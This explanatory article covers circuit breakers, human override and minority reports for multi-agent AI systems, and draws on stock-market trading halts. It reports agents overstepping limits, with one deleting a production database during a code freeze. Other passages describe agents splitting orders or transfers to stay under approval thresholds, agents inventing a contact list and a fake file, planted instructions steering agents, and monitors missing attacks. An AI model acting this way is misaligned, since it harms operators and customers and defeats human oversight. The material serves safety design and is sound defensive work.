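# Circuit breakers, human override and dissent presentation in multi-agent AI systems

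## What are these three safety nets, and why do groups of AI agents need them?

Circuit breakers, human override and dissent presentation are three safeguards for systems in which several AI agents work together, where one agent's mistake can spread to the others before anybody notices. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule, outside the agents, that slows, diverts or halts them when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Human override is a person's power to reject, pause, change, take over, undo or end what the agents are doing. Dissent presentation means recording disagreement among the agents and showing it to a person in a form they can act on. A breaker gives people time to judge whether to use the override, and seeing where the agents disagree helps them decide what to check.

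### Agents and the people who run them

In this field, an agent is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the loop. The model plans its next step, acts through tools such as a database or a payment system, observes the result, and starts again. The software turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model. It can also include an approval gate, where an action must wait for a person's decision. Because of the loop, an agent can change its approach halfway through a task, which makes it more useful than a fixed script but also harder to predict.

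A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another, which may happen through messages or through a file they all read and write. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator splits a job into parts and hands them to specialised sub-agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the sub-agents generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all the work that follows suffers. The operator is the person or team responsible for the running system.

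An insurer might handle home claims this way. An intake agent reads the customer's form, photographs and invoices and fills in a record. A coverage agent compares the record with the policy, an assessment agent judges the damage and repair cost, and a fraud agent looks for warning signs. The orchestrator hands out these tasks, collects the answers and drafts a decision. A payment agent then sends the money. The operator is a claims department team that can ask claims handlers to look into individual cases.

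The German insurance group Allianz runs a similar system, Project Nemo. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how Allianz launched it in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under AUD 500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. Of its seven agents, one plans, one oversees data security, and four check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount to pay. The seventh, an audit agent, summarizes the others' decisions for a person, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says this final review comes less than five minutes after the customer files the claim. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers. It also reports that 49.7% of claims in the group's German pet insurance went through fully automatically in 2025.

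So companies decide product by product whether to include an approval gate. Even in Project Nemo, the person who decides receives a summary that an agent wrote. If the summary leaves out a doubt, the person may never learn of it.

After consulting insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, Reid and colleagues concluded in 2026 that companies rarely build agents to coordinate with one another, though coding tools that start helper agents are an exception. Customer-facing systems mostly pass a query and its full context from one agent to the next, and often only one agent is active at a time, so the agents have little room to misunderstand one another. The imagined insurer goes further than this. If a customer's personal agent files the claim, that agent also becomes part of the system, though the insurer does not run it and cannot switch it off.

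### Where the three ideas come from

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when a fault makes it dangerous, and in an ordinary building the current stays off until somebody resets the breaker. Programmers borrowed the idea for software that depends on other software. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making it popular. When one service stops answering, programs waiting for it can run out of resources and fail too. A software breaker counts failed calls and, past a set number, blocks further ones. After a pause, it can let a trial call through and, if that works, return to normal.

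Agents often fail differently from broken services, which return an error or nothing at all. An agent that misjudges a claim returns a complete, tidy answer that is wrong, and a circuit breaker that counts errors would let it pass.

Stock markets took up the term too. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, and the following year US securities and futures markets adopted rules for halting trade together after steep falls. According to the *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers*, they wanted orderly halts, planned beforehand, in place of the improvised ones that happen when buyers run out. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of a 2024 training method that interrupts harmful processing inside a model, which is a different thing.)

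Toyota's history includes two precedents for the stop button, one automatic and one human. Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* describes a loom that shut itself down when a thread broke, so that one worker could run several looms. Workers on Toyota's production lines can also pull a stop cord, which lights up a board and calls for help. The loom could react only to faults its inventor had foreseen, while a worker who is watching can react to anything that looks wrong.

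Besides the stop, human override at the insurer includes refusing a payment at the approval gate, pausing the agents mid-task, and reversing a decision afterwards. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output separately from the ability to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The stop has to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, in which it does no further harm and people can inspect it. Cutting the power halfway through a batch of transfers, with no record of which ones went out, would stop the insurer's agents but not leave the system in a safe state.

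The best-known precedent for dissent presentation comes from the courts. John Marshall, an early chief justice of the US Supreme Court, wanted his colleagues to speak in "one voice", according to a review of Urofsky's book *Dissent and the Supreme Court*. A later chief justice, Charles Evans Hughes, defended dissent. Gaffney's *The Importance of Dissent and the Imperative of Judicial Civility* quotes his description of a dissent as an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day", when another decision may correct the court's error. Among agents, the counterpart is the minority report, a written record of the losing view and its reasons that is attached to the group's decision. An insurer's minority report has to reach a claims handler before the claim is paid, because a correction years later is of little use to the insurer.

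### What a group adds to the risks of one agent

A single agent can invent facts, lose track of a long task or give a different answer when a question is reworded. Testing each agent for these faults does not show how a group of agents will behave. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that individually well-behaved models can still fail together, because one model's output becomes the next one's input and small deviations can grow as they are passed along. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it does not measure how often such failures occur.

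Some evidence suggests that multi-agent systems can fail at handoffs, the points where one agent passes its work to another. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination, such as agents withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. They also report Barrak's study of a chain of three agents, a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents, including the critic, corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

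One remedy is to replace free text at the handoff with a fixed form. For insurance claims, Reid and colleagues suggest fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. A form exposes missing information but does much less about a wrong figure, because an incorrect amount fits the field as well as the correct one.

When something goes wrong, the operator has to find out where. Each agent has a record of only its own part of the work, so the reasoning behind one claim is spread across several logs. Those logs may have gaps, and even complete logs may not show which step mattered. Sometimes no single step was decisive, because the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logging helps to fill gaps and identify a decisive step, but it can't help when no such step exists.

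Speed and copying make all this worse. After a storm, the insurer can start a hundred copies of its intake agent within minutes. Unlike a hundred newly hired clerks, the copies tend to make the same mistake. Past some volume, the agents produce more decisions than the reviewers can examine, a condition called oversight saturation.

The hardest behaviour to foresee is the kind that no agent shows alone. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues illustrates this with an invented retailer, where one agent must keep products in stock and another must keep cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, and the cash agent delays the orders. When the stock agent starts marking every order as critical, the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999, which don't need approval.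 Both agents meet their own targets while the company loses money.

In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount how, in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while four agents were organising an event. Asked to look the list up, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, until a person stepped in to end the search. These models are now old, and newer ones may well be harder to fool, but the case shows that being able to correct agents is different from being able to stop them.

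Groups also have an advantage. The same 2025 report by Reid and colleagues acknowledges that several agents can cancel out one another's errors by voting or averaging their answers. This works as long as the errors are independent. If agents share a model or defer to the majority, the vote can produce false consensus, which is agreement on a wrong conclusion, and the operator sees unanimity instead of a warning.

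### One wrong claim

Suppose a storm damages a customer's roof and water stains the ceiling below. The builder quotes $2,150 to patch the ceiling or $21,500 to replace all of it. The intake agent enters the higher figure.

A circuit breaker could catch this at the first handoff. A simple rule, run outside the agents, would compare the amount with what the insurer usually pays for a stained ceiling and send the claim to a person if the amount is much higher. But the rule depends on how the intake agent recorded the case. If the agent filed it as "storm damage, roof and ceiling", $21,500 would look ordinary and the claim would proceed.

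The coverage agent correctly confirms that the policy covers storms and that the sum is below the limit. The fraud agent, also correctly, finds that the builder is licensed and the customer has a clean history. Only the assessment agent raises a doubt. It sees a stain about a metre wide in the photographs and notes that full replacement seems excessive. The orchestrator weighs this one doubt against two clear passes and drafts a recommendation to pay $21,500, with all checks marked complete. If the system keeps the objection as a minority report, it is attached to the draft. Otherwise it stays in the assessment agent's log, where somebody may find it months later.

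The approval gate comes next, if the insurer has one for sums of this size. A claims handler can reject the payment, change it to $2,150 or ring the builder. A busy handler who sees only "All checks complete" has little reason to open the quote. With a note that the photographs show a small stain and the quote contains a cheaper option, the handler can verify both in a minute and is much more likely to use the same authority well.

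Now suppose there is no gate below $25,000, and every copy of the intake agent reads two-option quotes the same way. If sixty claims like this one arrive in a morning, the insurer overpays $19,350 on each, about $1.16 million in all. A breaker on total payouts per hour could pause the payment agent without any information about which claims are wrong, or whether any are. A single wrong claim would never trip it. An insurer should also expect high payouts after a storm, so the pause may be a false alarm, and a person has to check.

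By the time the circuit breaker trips, some of the money has gone. A payment is a side effect, a change that an agent makes in the outside world, so halting the payment agent prevents further transfers but doesn't reverse those already made. The person overriding the system can then only write to customers one by one to ask for the money back, and some of them will already have paid the builder.

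## How does an automatic circuit breaker for AI agents work?

To set up a circuit breaker, an operator chooses a signal to count, a time window, a threshold, and an action that follows when the count reaches the threshold. For example, an online shop that lets an agent pay refunds might set the threshold at 25 refunds within an hour. At the 25th, the payment system stops accepting refund orders from the agent and alerts the support team.

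The breaker's count has to run in ordinary software on the path between the agent and the money, because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch the database, but no software enforced it. The paper's own system also had a limit that operators could read but no code enforced, and nobody could have noticed this from the outside. Asking which test fails if somebody deletes the enforcement would have exposed the gap, and the same question applies to any breaker.

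### Closed, open and half-open

A software breaker has three states. It lets requests through when closed, blocks them when open, and lets through only a trial request when half-open. These terms sound backwards at first because programmers took them from electricity.

*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example. Eleven coding agents were sharing one account with a model provider, and three crashed when connections failed. The remedy was a program that relays the agents' requests to the model and includes a breaker. If at least half of 20 requests fail, the breaker opens and every agent immediately gets an error that says when to try again. After ten seconds, the breaker lets one request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

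Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests similar numbers, with the breaker opening when half the calls fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out, and trying again every 30 seconds. It also recommends storing the breaker's state where every agent can read it, so that agents don't each have to discover the same outage.

A trial request is a good way to test whether a server has recovered, but it reveals little about an agent's judgement. If the refund agent has misread the returns policy, a trial refund will go through without any error, and the breaker will close while the agent is still misreading the policy. When suspicious behaviour has tripped the breaker, the half-open state needs a different test. The shop could let the agent draft its next ten refunds and have an employee check them before the shop pays them.

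### Signals

Spending can reveal a faulty agent even when all its requests succeed. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. A loop that costs a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anybody notices. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, reports that one runaway agent spent about $15 before people detected it, and estimates that ten or more in parallel could cost over $100 an hour. Khan objects that the usual budget alerts fire after the money for the call has been spent.

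Repetition is another signal. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found 74 potential endless loops in 47 of them. Typically, the model's answer fails a format check and the program retries without a limit. The crudest protection is a cap on steps. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps by default, according to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026). A cap guarantees that the run ends, but it also stops legitimate tasks that need more steps.

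An operator can also watch the traffic between agents in a group. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on governing large markets of agents, suggests three triggers: a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource, and the rate at which agents produce new tools. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports advice to route agents' data-access calls through a single gateway, where sudden spikes in calls or unusually large data pulls stand out.

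All of these signals measure activity, and the operator has to infer harm from it. A shop would want to limit both the number of refunds and their total value, because a breaker that only counts refunds will pass a single refund of $50,000, and one that only adds up the amounts may miss hundreds of wrongful $5 refunds.

### From slowing agents down to stopping them

If a breaker can only stop everything, each trip is disruptive, so the operator will set the threshold high. Milder responses allow earlier action. *SPOQ* recommends a warning when spending reaches 80% of the limit, a slower pace at 90% and a halt at 100%. The system built by Agyemang and colleagues warns an agent at 85%. At 100% it saves the agent's state to disk before stopping it, so the work isn't lost.

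A halt can also vary in scope. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. It works by blocking the credentials an agent needs for its task. (Whether a halt reaches every agent is a separate problem.)

Tomašev and colleagues apply the same idea to a market in which many firms' agents trade. At the mildest level, the market's software automatically raises transaction costs for unusually fast agents or limits how often they can call a service. It can do this in just one part of the market. At the severest level, it pauses all non-essential agent activity. For agents that hoard computing power or create new agents very quickly, they add automatic quarantine and strict resource quotas. A halt also triggers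 an analysis, and full operation resumes only after the analysis identifies the kind of anomaly and, if necessary, someone contains it.

The paper gives no threshold values or test results, so whoever runs such a market would have to work out the numbers. Raising costs may be the weakest of its measures. The paper proposes a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage agents from flooding others with offers or requests, and acknowledges that this has its own risks. The tax can discourage an agent that weighs costs against benefits, but an agent stuck in a loop may keep paying until its budget runs out, in which case the tax acts only as an indirect spending limit.

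In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues explain why a shared marketplace might need breakers even if no single agent is at fault. Suppose one insurer cuts its price slightly, and thousands of shopping agents switch their customers to it on the same day. The insurer responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all switch to whichever rival is now cheapest, so the market swings back and forth.

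Reid and colleagues propose two remedies. The marketplace would have to run both, since no participant can see the whole pattern. One is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which slows the cycle and gives firms and regulators time to respond. The other is a tiered breaker that measures how strongly agents are switching together and limits or pauses their trades, much as stock exchanges do after steep falls. In a related example, a marketplace automatically suspends sellers whose agents raise prices together.

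Unlike the breaker, the delay doesn't require anyone to recognise the danger first. But it slows every honest transaction, which is a problem for a customer whose insurance expires tonight.

A breaker can also divert work, which is a middle option between slowing an agent and stopping it. AWS recommends trying fallbacks in order: another tool with the same function, then a reduced service, then a person. It warns against falling back silently, because users would get worse answers without understanding why. People can also handle only a limited number of requests. If a faulty agent produces 600 refund requests an hour and an employee needs five minutes for each, the shop would need 50 employees to prevent a backlog.

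### False trips and runaway loops

Suppose the shop's agent pays 12 refunds an hour on average. The hourly count varies by chance and occasionally reaches 25, which trips the breaker. If customers ask for refunds independently of one another and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k refunds in an hour is 12^k · e^(−12) / k!. Summing this for k ≥ 25 gives about 0.00069. A year has 8,760 hours, so the breaker trips about six times a year although nothing is wrong.

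The shop can tolerate that for a single agent, but a company with 1,000 such breakers gets about 16 false trips a day, and somebody has to look into each one.

Now suppose a software fault makes the agent issue 10 refunds a minute, at $40 each. The breaker stops it at the 25th refund, after two and a half minutes, and the shop loses $1,000. Without the breaker, the shop would lose $24,000 in an hour.

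The estimate of six false trips a year assumes that the count resets to zero on the hour. A loop that begins shortly before the hour can then issue 49 refunds before the breaker stops it, 24 before the reset and 25 after. A rolling window, which always covers the past 60 minutes, prevents this. But it raises the false trips to roughly 43 a year, because 25 legitimate refunds can fall by chance within any 60-minute period, not just within a clock hour. Raising the threshold to 30 brings false trips below one a year, even with the rolling window. The higher threshold is the better choice here, since it lets the loop run only 30 seconds longer and pay five more refunds.

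In practice, the false trips would be more frequent than this, because refunds are not independent. A faulty batch of kettles produces a wave of them, and so does the week after Christmas. The shop could let the threshold adjust to recent traffic, but the breaker might then fail to trip when it should. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a paper on software that reorganises groups of agents when one of them has too much to do, used a trigger that compared each agent's load with the 95th percentile of all its earlier values. During a sustained overload, the percentile rose along with the load, so the trigger never fired. The fix was to calculate the threshold from the first 20 measurements and then freeze it. But a frozen threshold goes out of date as the business grows, so somebody has to review it periodically.

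### Twenty agents, each within its limit

The shop now runs 20 refund agents, each with its own breaker set to trip at 25 refunds an hour. Together they normally pay 240 an hour. If a misleading notice about a product recall leads each agent to pay 24 an hour, the total doubles to 480, but no breaker trips.

A single breaker on the combined total would catch this. Large totals fluctuate less, relative to their size, than small ones, so by the same Poisson calculation a shared threshold of 300 an hour would produce only about one false trip a year.

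Agents that share a spending limit can exceed it if they check the remaining budget at the same time. Suppose $100 is left and 20 agents check it at the same moment. Each finds enough for a $60 purchase, and together they spend $1,200. Khan found this pattern in 11 of the catalogued cases and reproduced it in a test, where agents working in parallel exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. With a counter that let only one agent at a time check and deduct, none of the 30 runs went over.

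In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated the problem on a larger scale with a company's purchasing agents. Each of 50 agents could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepted at most $250,000 of unrecoverable loss per trading day. An alert about rising prices then made buying look sensible to all the agents at once. Every order complied with the rules for individual agents, but the company exceeded its loss limit in all 300 runs.

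| Safeguard | Average loss as a multiple of the company's limit |
|---|---|
| Separate caps, 50 agents | 2.4 |
| Separate caps, 200 agents | 9.7 |
| Separate caps, 1,000 agents | 48 |
| Circuit breaker that registers losses at once | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker that registers losses late | 2.2 |
| Shared budget, reserved before each order | 0.48 |

The late breaker received data on losses 50 time steps after they occurred, and the rush of orders lasted 50 steps. The rush was almost over by the time the breaker halted the agents, so the breaker did hardly better than the separate caps. For a breaker that measures losses, a delay in the data can matter more than the exact threshold. The shop's refund counter avoids this delay because it counts orders as the agent issues them, before customers or accountants report a loss.

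The shared budget works differently from a breaker. Before each order, software outside the agents estimates how much the company would lose after cancelling whatever it can, and reserves that amount from the budget. The software refuses the order if the budget can't cover the amount, and returns the reserved sum if the company later cancels. The company lost business under this method, since only 14% of the orders in the rush went through, and ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period once the budget was spent. The method also depends on good estimates. When the software reserved half of what it should have, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs.

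Agents that receive the same information tend to act alike. In recorded test runs that Mohammadi analysed, a single instruction planted in a shared document or similar resource led, on average, 84% of the agents that came across it to take the same external action.

### Harm that stays below the threshold

Raising the threshold adds very little to the shop's losses from a fast loop, but it can add far more to losses from a slow error. Suppose the agent misreads one clause of the returns policy and pays three wrongful refunds an hour on top of its usual 12. With a threshold of 25 refunds per clock hour, the breaker takes nearly four days on average to trip, and by then the agent has paid about 270 wrongful refunds. With a threshold of 30, it takes about 100 days and more than 7,000 wrongful refunds. Even then, the trip looks exactly like a false one, so a support worker who checks only the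 last hour may well reset the breaker.

A second breaker with a longer window is much better at catching small, persistent errors. The agent normally pays 288 refunds a day, and with the error it pays 360. A daily threshold of 350 would trip on the first day of the error about seven times in ten, but would trip by chance less than once in ten years. Fast loops and small, persistent errors therefore need separate breakers on the same signal, with a short window for the first and a long window for the second.

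A breaker that measures the wrong thing will miss failures whatever time window it uses. If it only counts refunds, for example, it won't stop an agent that pays a normal 12 refunds an hour to the wrong customers. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures, which raise no alarm, in a system that connects personal agents to chat services. The system had circuit breakers and 4,286 automated software tests, but problems in roughly its first three months still led to 22 published incident reports. This was one small system with one human operator, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen elsewhere. But it shows that a system can have breakers and extensive testing and still suffer failures of a kind that neither was built to detect.

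Agents can also get past a threshold by dividing an action into smaller ones, as the invented retailer's stock agent did with its $9,999 orders. Mohammadi tested this with a $1.5 million transfer. The separate caps let the whole sum through when it was split into small enough pieces. The shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the simulated attacker divided the transfer, because it adds up the money at risk rather than counting payments.

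### Blocking an action or offering another way

Stopping an agent also stops its useful work, which can do more damage than the fault. If the refund agent also answers questions about deliveries, a full halt leaves those customers waiting too. The software can instead redirect the agent by refusing the forbidden action and giving it a reason or a permitted alternative. For example, the message "This refund is above your limit; send it to the support team" lets the agent pass the case on and continue its other work.

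*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks every action an agent proposes against a policy written in Lean, a language in which computers can verify proofs. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents without the guard completed 72.7% of the tasks but carried out at least 33 forbidden actions. With the guard, they carried out none. They completed 68.9% of the tasks when the guard refused actions without explanation and 70.9% when it added feedback. The drop with feedback could be due to chance, but the drop without it probably isn't. The two kinds of refusal differ by only two percentage points, though, and the effect varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5.

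Other experiments support this. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that ending a run as soon as a guard detects an attack noticeably reduced how many harmless tasks agents completed, whereas feedback improved both safety and completion. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested software that tracks where data flows and steers an agent that breaks a rule towards a safe alternative. On one benchmark, no attack succeeded and the agents completed more tasks than with no defence.

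The security company Check Point has also compared steering agents toward a safe alternative with plain blocking. The Finnish trade magazine ETN reported in November 2026, without giving figures, that steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and that steered agents finished their tasks almost as often as agents with no safeguard. Check Point promotes steering, so the result needs independent support, and the other experiments provide some.

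How often a guard blocks actions seems to matter as much as the messages it sends the agent. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests agents against people who try to manipulate them in conversation. One guard blocked 7.1% of the actions it checked, and nearly 92% of the episodes in which it stepped in ended safely because the agent corrected itself. A stricter guard blocked 32.2% of the actions without a proportional gain in safety. In 101 harmless episodes, the stricter guard never approved an action the agent was entitled to take, and 100 of those episodes failed.

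These tests deal mostly with single agents and single actions. Redirecting a group is harder, since 20 agents sent to the same alternative may overload it. Agents can also learn the limit from feedback. "Orders above $10,000 need approval" is the information the retailer's stock agent needed to start splitting its orders. When the limit is a sum of money, the breaker should apply it to a shared total as well as explain it.

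Redirection is also unsuitable for some faults. Check Point distinguishes an agent hijacked by an attacker from one that merely pursues its task too persistently. A hijacked agent needs an immediate, automatic stop because a person can't react quickly enough, while the persistent agent, which the company considers far more common, usually needs only redirection. The breaker may not be able to distinguish the two. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) addresses this by limiting the number of attempts. Its guard can pass an action, block it or return corrective feedback, and the agent may revise its plan and try again. If the agent uses up its attempts, the guard permanently blocks the action and sends a person the full history. A hijacked agent still gets a few tries, which is acceptable only if the guard blocks each one.

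### Agents that watch other agents

A counter can't detect that the refund agent is paying the wrong customers. That requires comparing each refund with the order and the customer's complaint, which a second agent can do much faster than a person. The second agent's verdict then trips the breaker. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a similar commercial product that automatically stops an agent when its security score falls below a set level. CrowdStrike's own switch instead leaves the decision to a human administrator.

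A supervising agent may miss the same problems as the agents it watches. According to Bisconti and colleagues, supervising models are built in much the same way as the models they supervise, so they can inherit the same biases. Several supervisors that agree can also share the same errors. If the refund agent misreads a clause of the returns policy, a supervisor running on the same model may misread it too and approve every wrongful refund. Bisconti and colleagues recommend different kinds of signal, several independent ways of observing the agents, and separate powers for different supervisors. By that advice, the shop should keep the simple refund counter even after it buys a supervising agent, because although the counter can't judge a refund, it can't misread the policy.

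Automated monitoring can detect some attacks much more reliably than others. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its own monitoring ten times each, according to company figures that Axios reported in September 2026. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. Running the same monitor again would help with those 12, but the operator needs a different monitor or a different kind of signal to catch the 20 that it always missed.

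Supervising agents also raise false alarms. Suppose the supervisor wrongly objects to 1% of correct refunds, which would be a good error rate for a person. The refund agent pays 288 refunds a day, so the supervisor would raise about three false alarms a day, compared with six a year for the simple counter. If each alarm halted the agent, the shop would soon switch the supervisor off.

The shop can avoid this by giving the two triggers different effects. When the supervisor objects, the software holds that one refund for an employee to check and lets the others continue. When the counter reaches its threshold, the software stops the agent altogether. A mistaken objection delays one customer's refund by an hour or so, and a runaway loop still ends within minutes, even if the supervisor never objects.

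## What have automatic trading halts in stock markets shown?

US exchanges have had automatic halts since 1988, and computer programs now do much of the trading they interrupt. Tomašev and colleagues draw on this experience when they propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents. The halts have a decent record of stopping trade in an orderly way, but economists still disagree about whether they calm traders or frighten them.

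### The American rules

The market-wide breaker follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

These numbers came from trial and error, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), a panel of exchanges and trading firms. The original 1988 rule halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by either of two fixed numbers of points, equal at the time to falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices then rose for years, so the same number of points became a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the limits in early 1997, but not by enough. When the breaker first tripped, that October,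 the Dow was down only 4.54%. It had fallen at least that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first level at 10%. This proved too high in 2010, when a crash of about 9% did not trigger a halt.

Single shares have had their own rule since that crash. The exchanges first tried simple halts and then replaced them with price bands, according to the US securities regulator (SEC)'s *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). For a large company's share that has traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes, the band normally runs from $23.75 to $26.25, and no trade may take place outside it. If the lowest offer falls to $23.75, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes unless all the shares offered at that price are bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds. It then reopens trading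 with an auction, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains.

The band follows recent prices, so it moves down with a slow decline and doesn't trigger a halt. The market-wide rule compares the index with the previous day's close, so a slow decline can trigger a halt if enough shares fall. Together, the two rules work much like the online shop's hourly and daily refund counters.

### Four episodes

On 6 May 2010, an automated program was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 as the market fell. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in these futures for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price stabilised when trading resumed.

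The program went on selling until 2:51 despite the pause, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause worked because it gave other traders time to step in. Individual shares had no such pause, and some traded at one cent. The halt lasted five seconds, which is long for a trading program but barely enough for a person to read a headline. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later praised the halt but warned that it could be too short after major news.

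The halts of 24 August 2015 were less helpful. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) notes that S&P 500 futures had fallen to their 5% limit before the stock market opened. When it opened, safeguards against steep falls kept nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds from trading on the New York Stock Exchange. The funds themselves were trading, but their value was hard to judge without prices for those securities. The funds' prices dropped fast and set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the funds' halts to a surge in trading just as fewer traders were willing to take the other side. On either account, stopping one part of a connected system did not protect the rest, and it may have made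 things worse.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% limit seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both limits again, the whole session lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

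Something similar had happened in the United States in October 1997. The two levels that triggered halts were also close together, and the second also ended trading for the day, which may have encouraged people to sell as soon as the first halt was over. Today's US levels of 7% and 13% are much further apart.

The current US rule had its first real test in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it halted the market four times in ten days. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But the index fell further after each halt, and the group was made up of the exchanges that run the breaker and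 firms that trade on those exchanges.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a more independent comparison, found mixed but mostly favourable results. Prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but people traded more and bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

One step in this well-rehearsed system was still manual. CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff waited for the news on a conference call and then halted futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

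### Knight Capital and the kill function

Market halts protect prices, but a single firm can ruin itself without triggering one. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers. That server still held old code that could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

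Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router or guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Operators who don't yet understand a fault should usually stop the system before trying to fix it.

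The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill functionality. The firm must test its controls every year at twice the highest volume of the past six months.

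*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, allows a mix of switches and procedures instead of a single kill switch, provided that one decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them at once. As a backstop, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to do so.

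Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because its router would have sent new ones. Firms also need to switch off the algorithm, which the EU rules provide for as well.

### The magnet effect

A halt that traders can see coming may change what they do beforehand. If trading halts when the market falls 7% and it has already fallen 6%, you may prefer to sell at once rather than be stuck with your shares. When many people do this, their selling pushes the market down to the 7% limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

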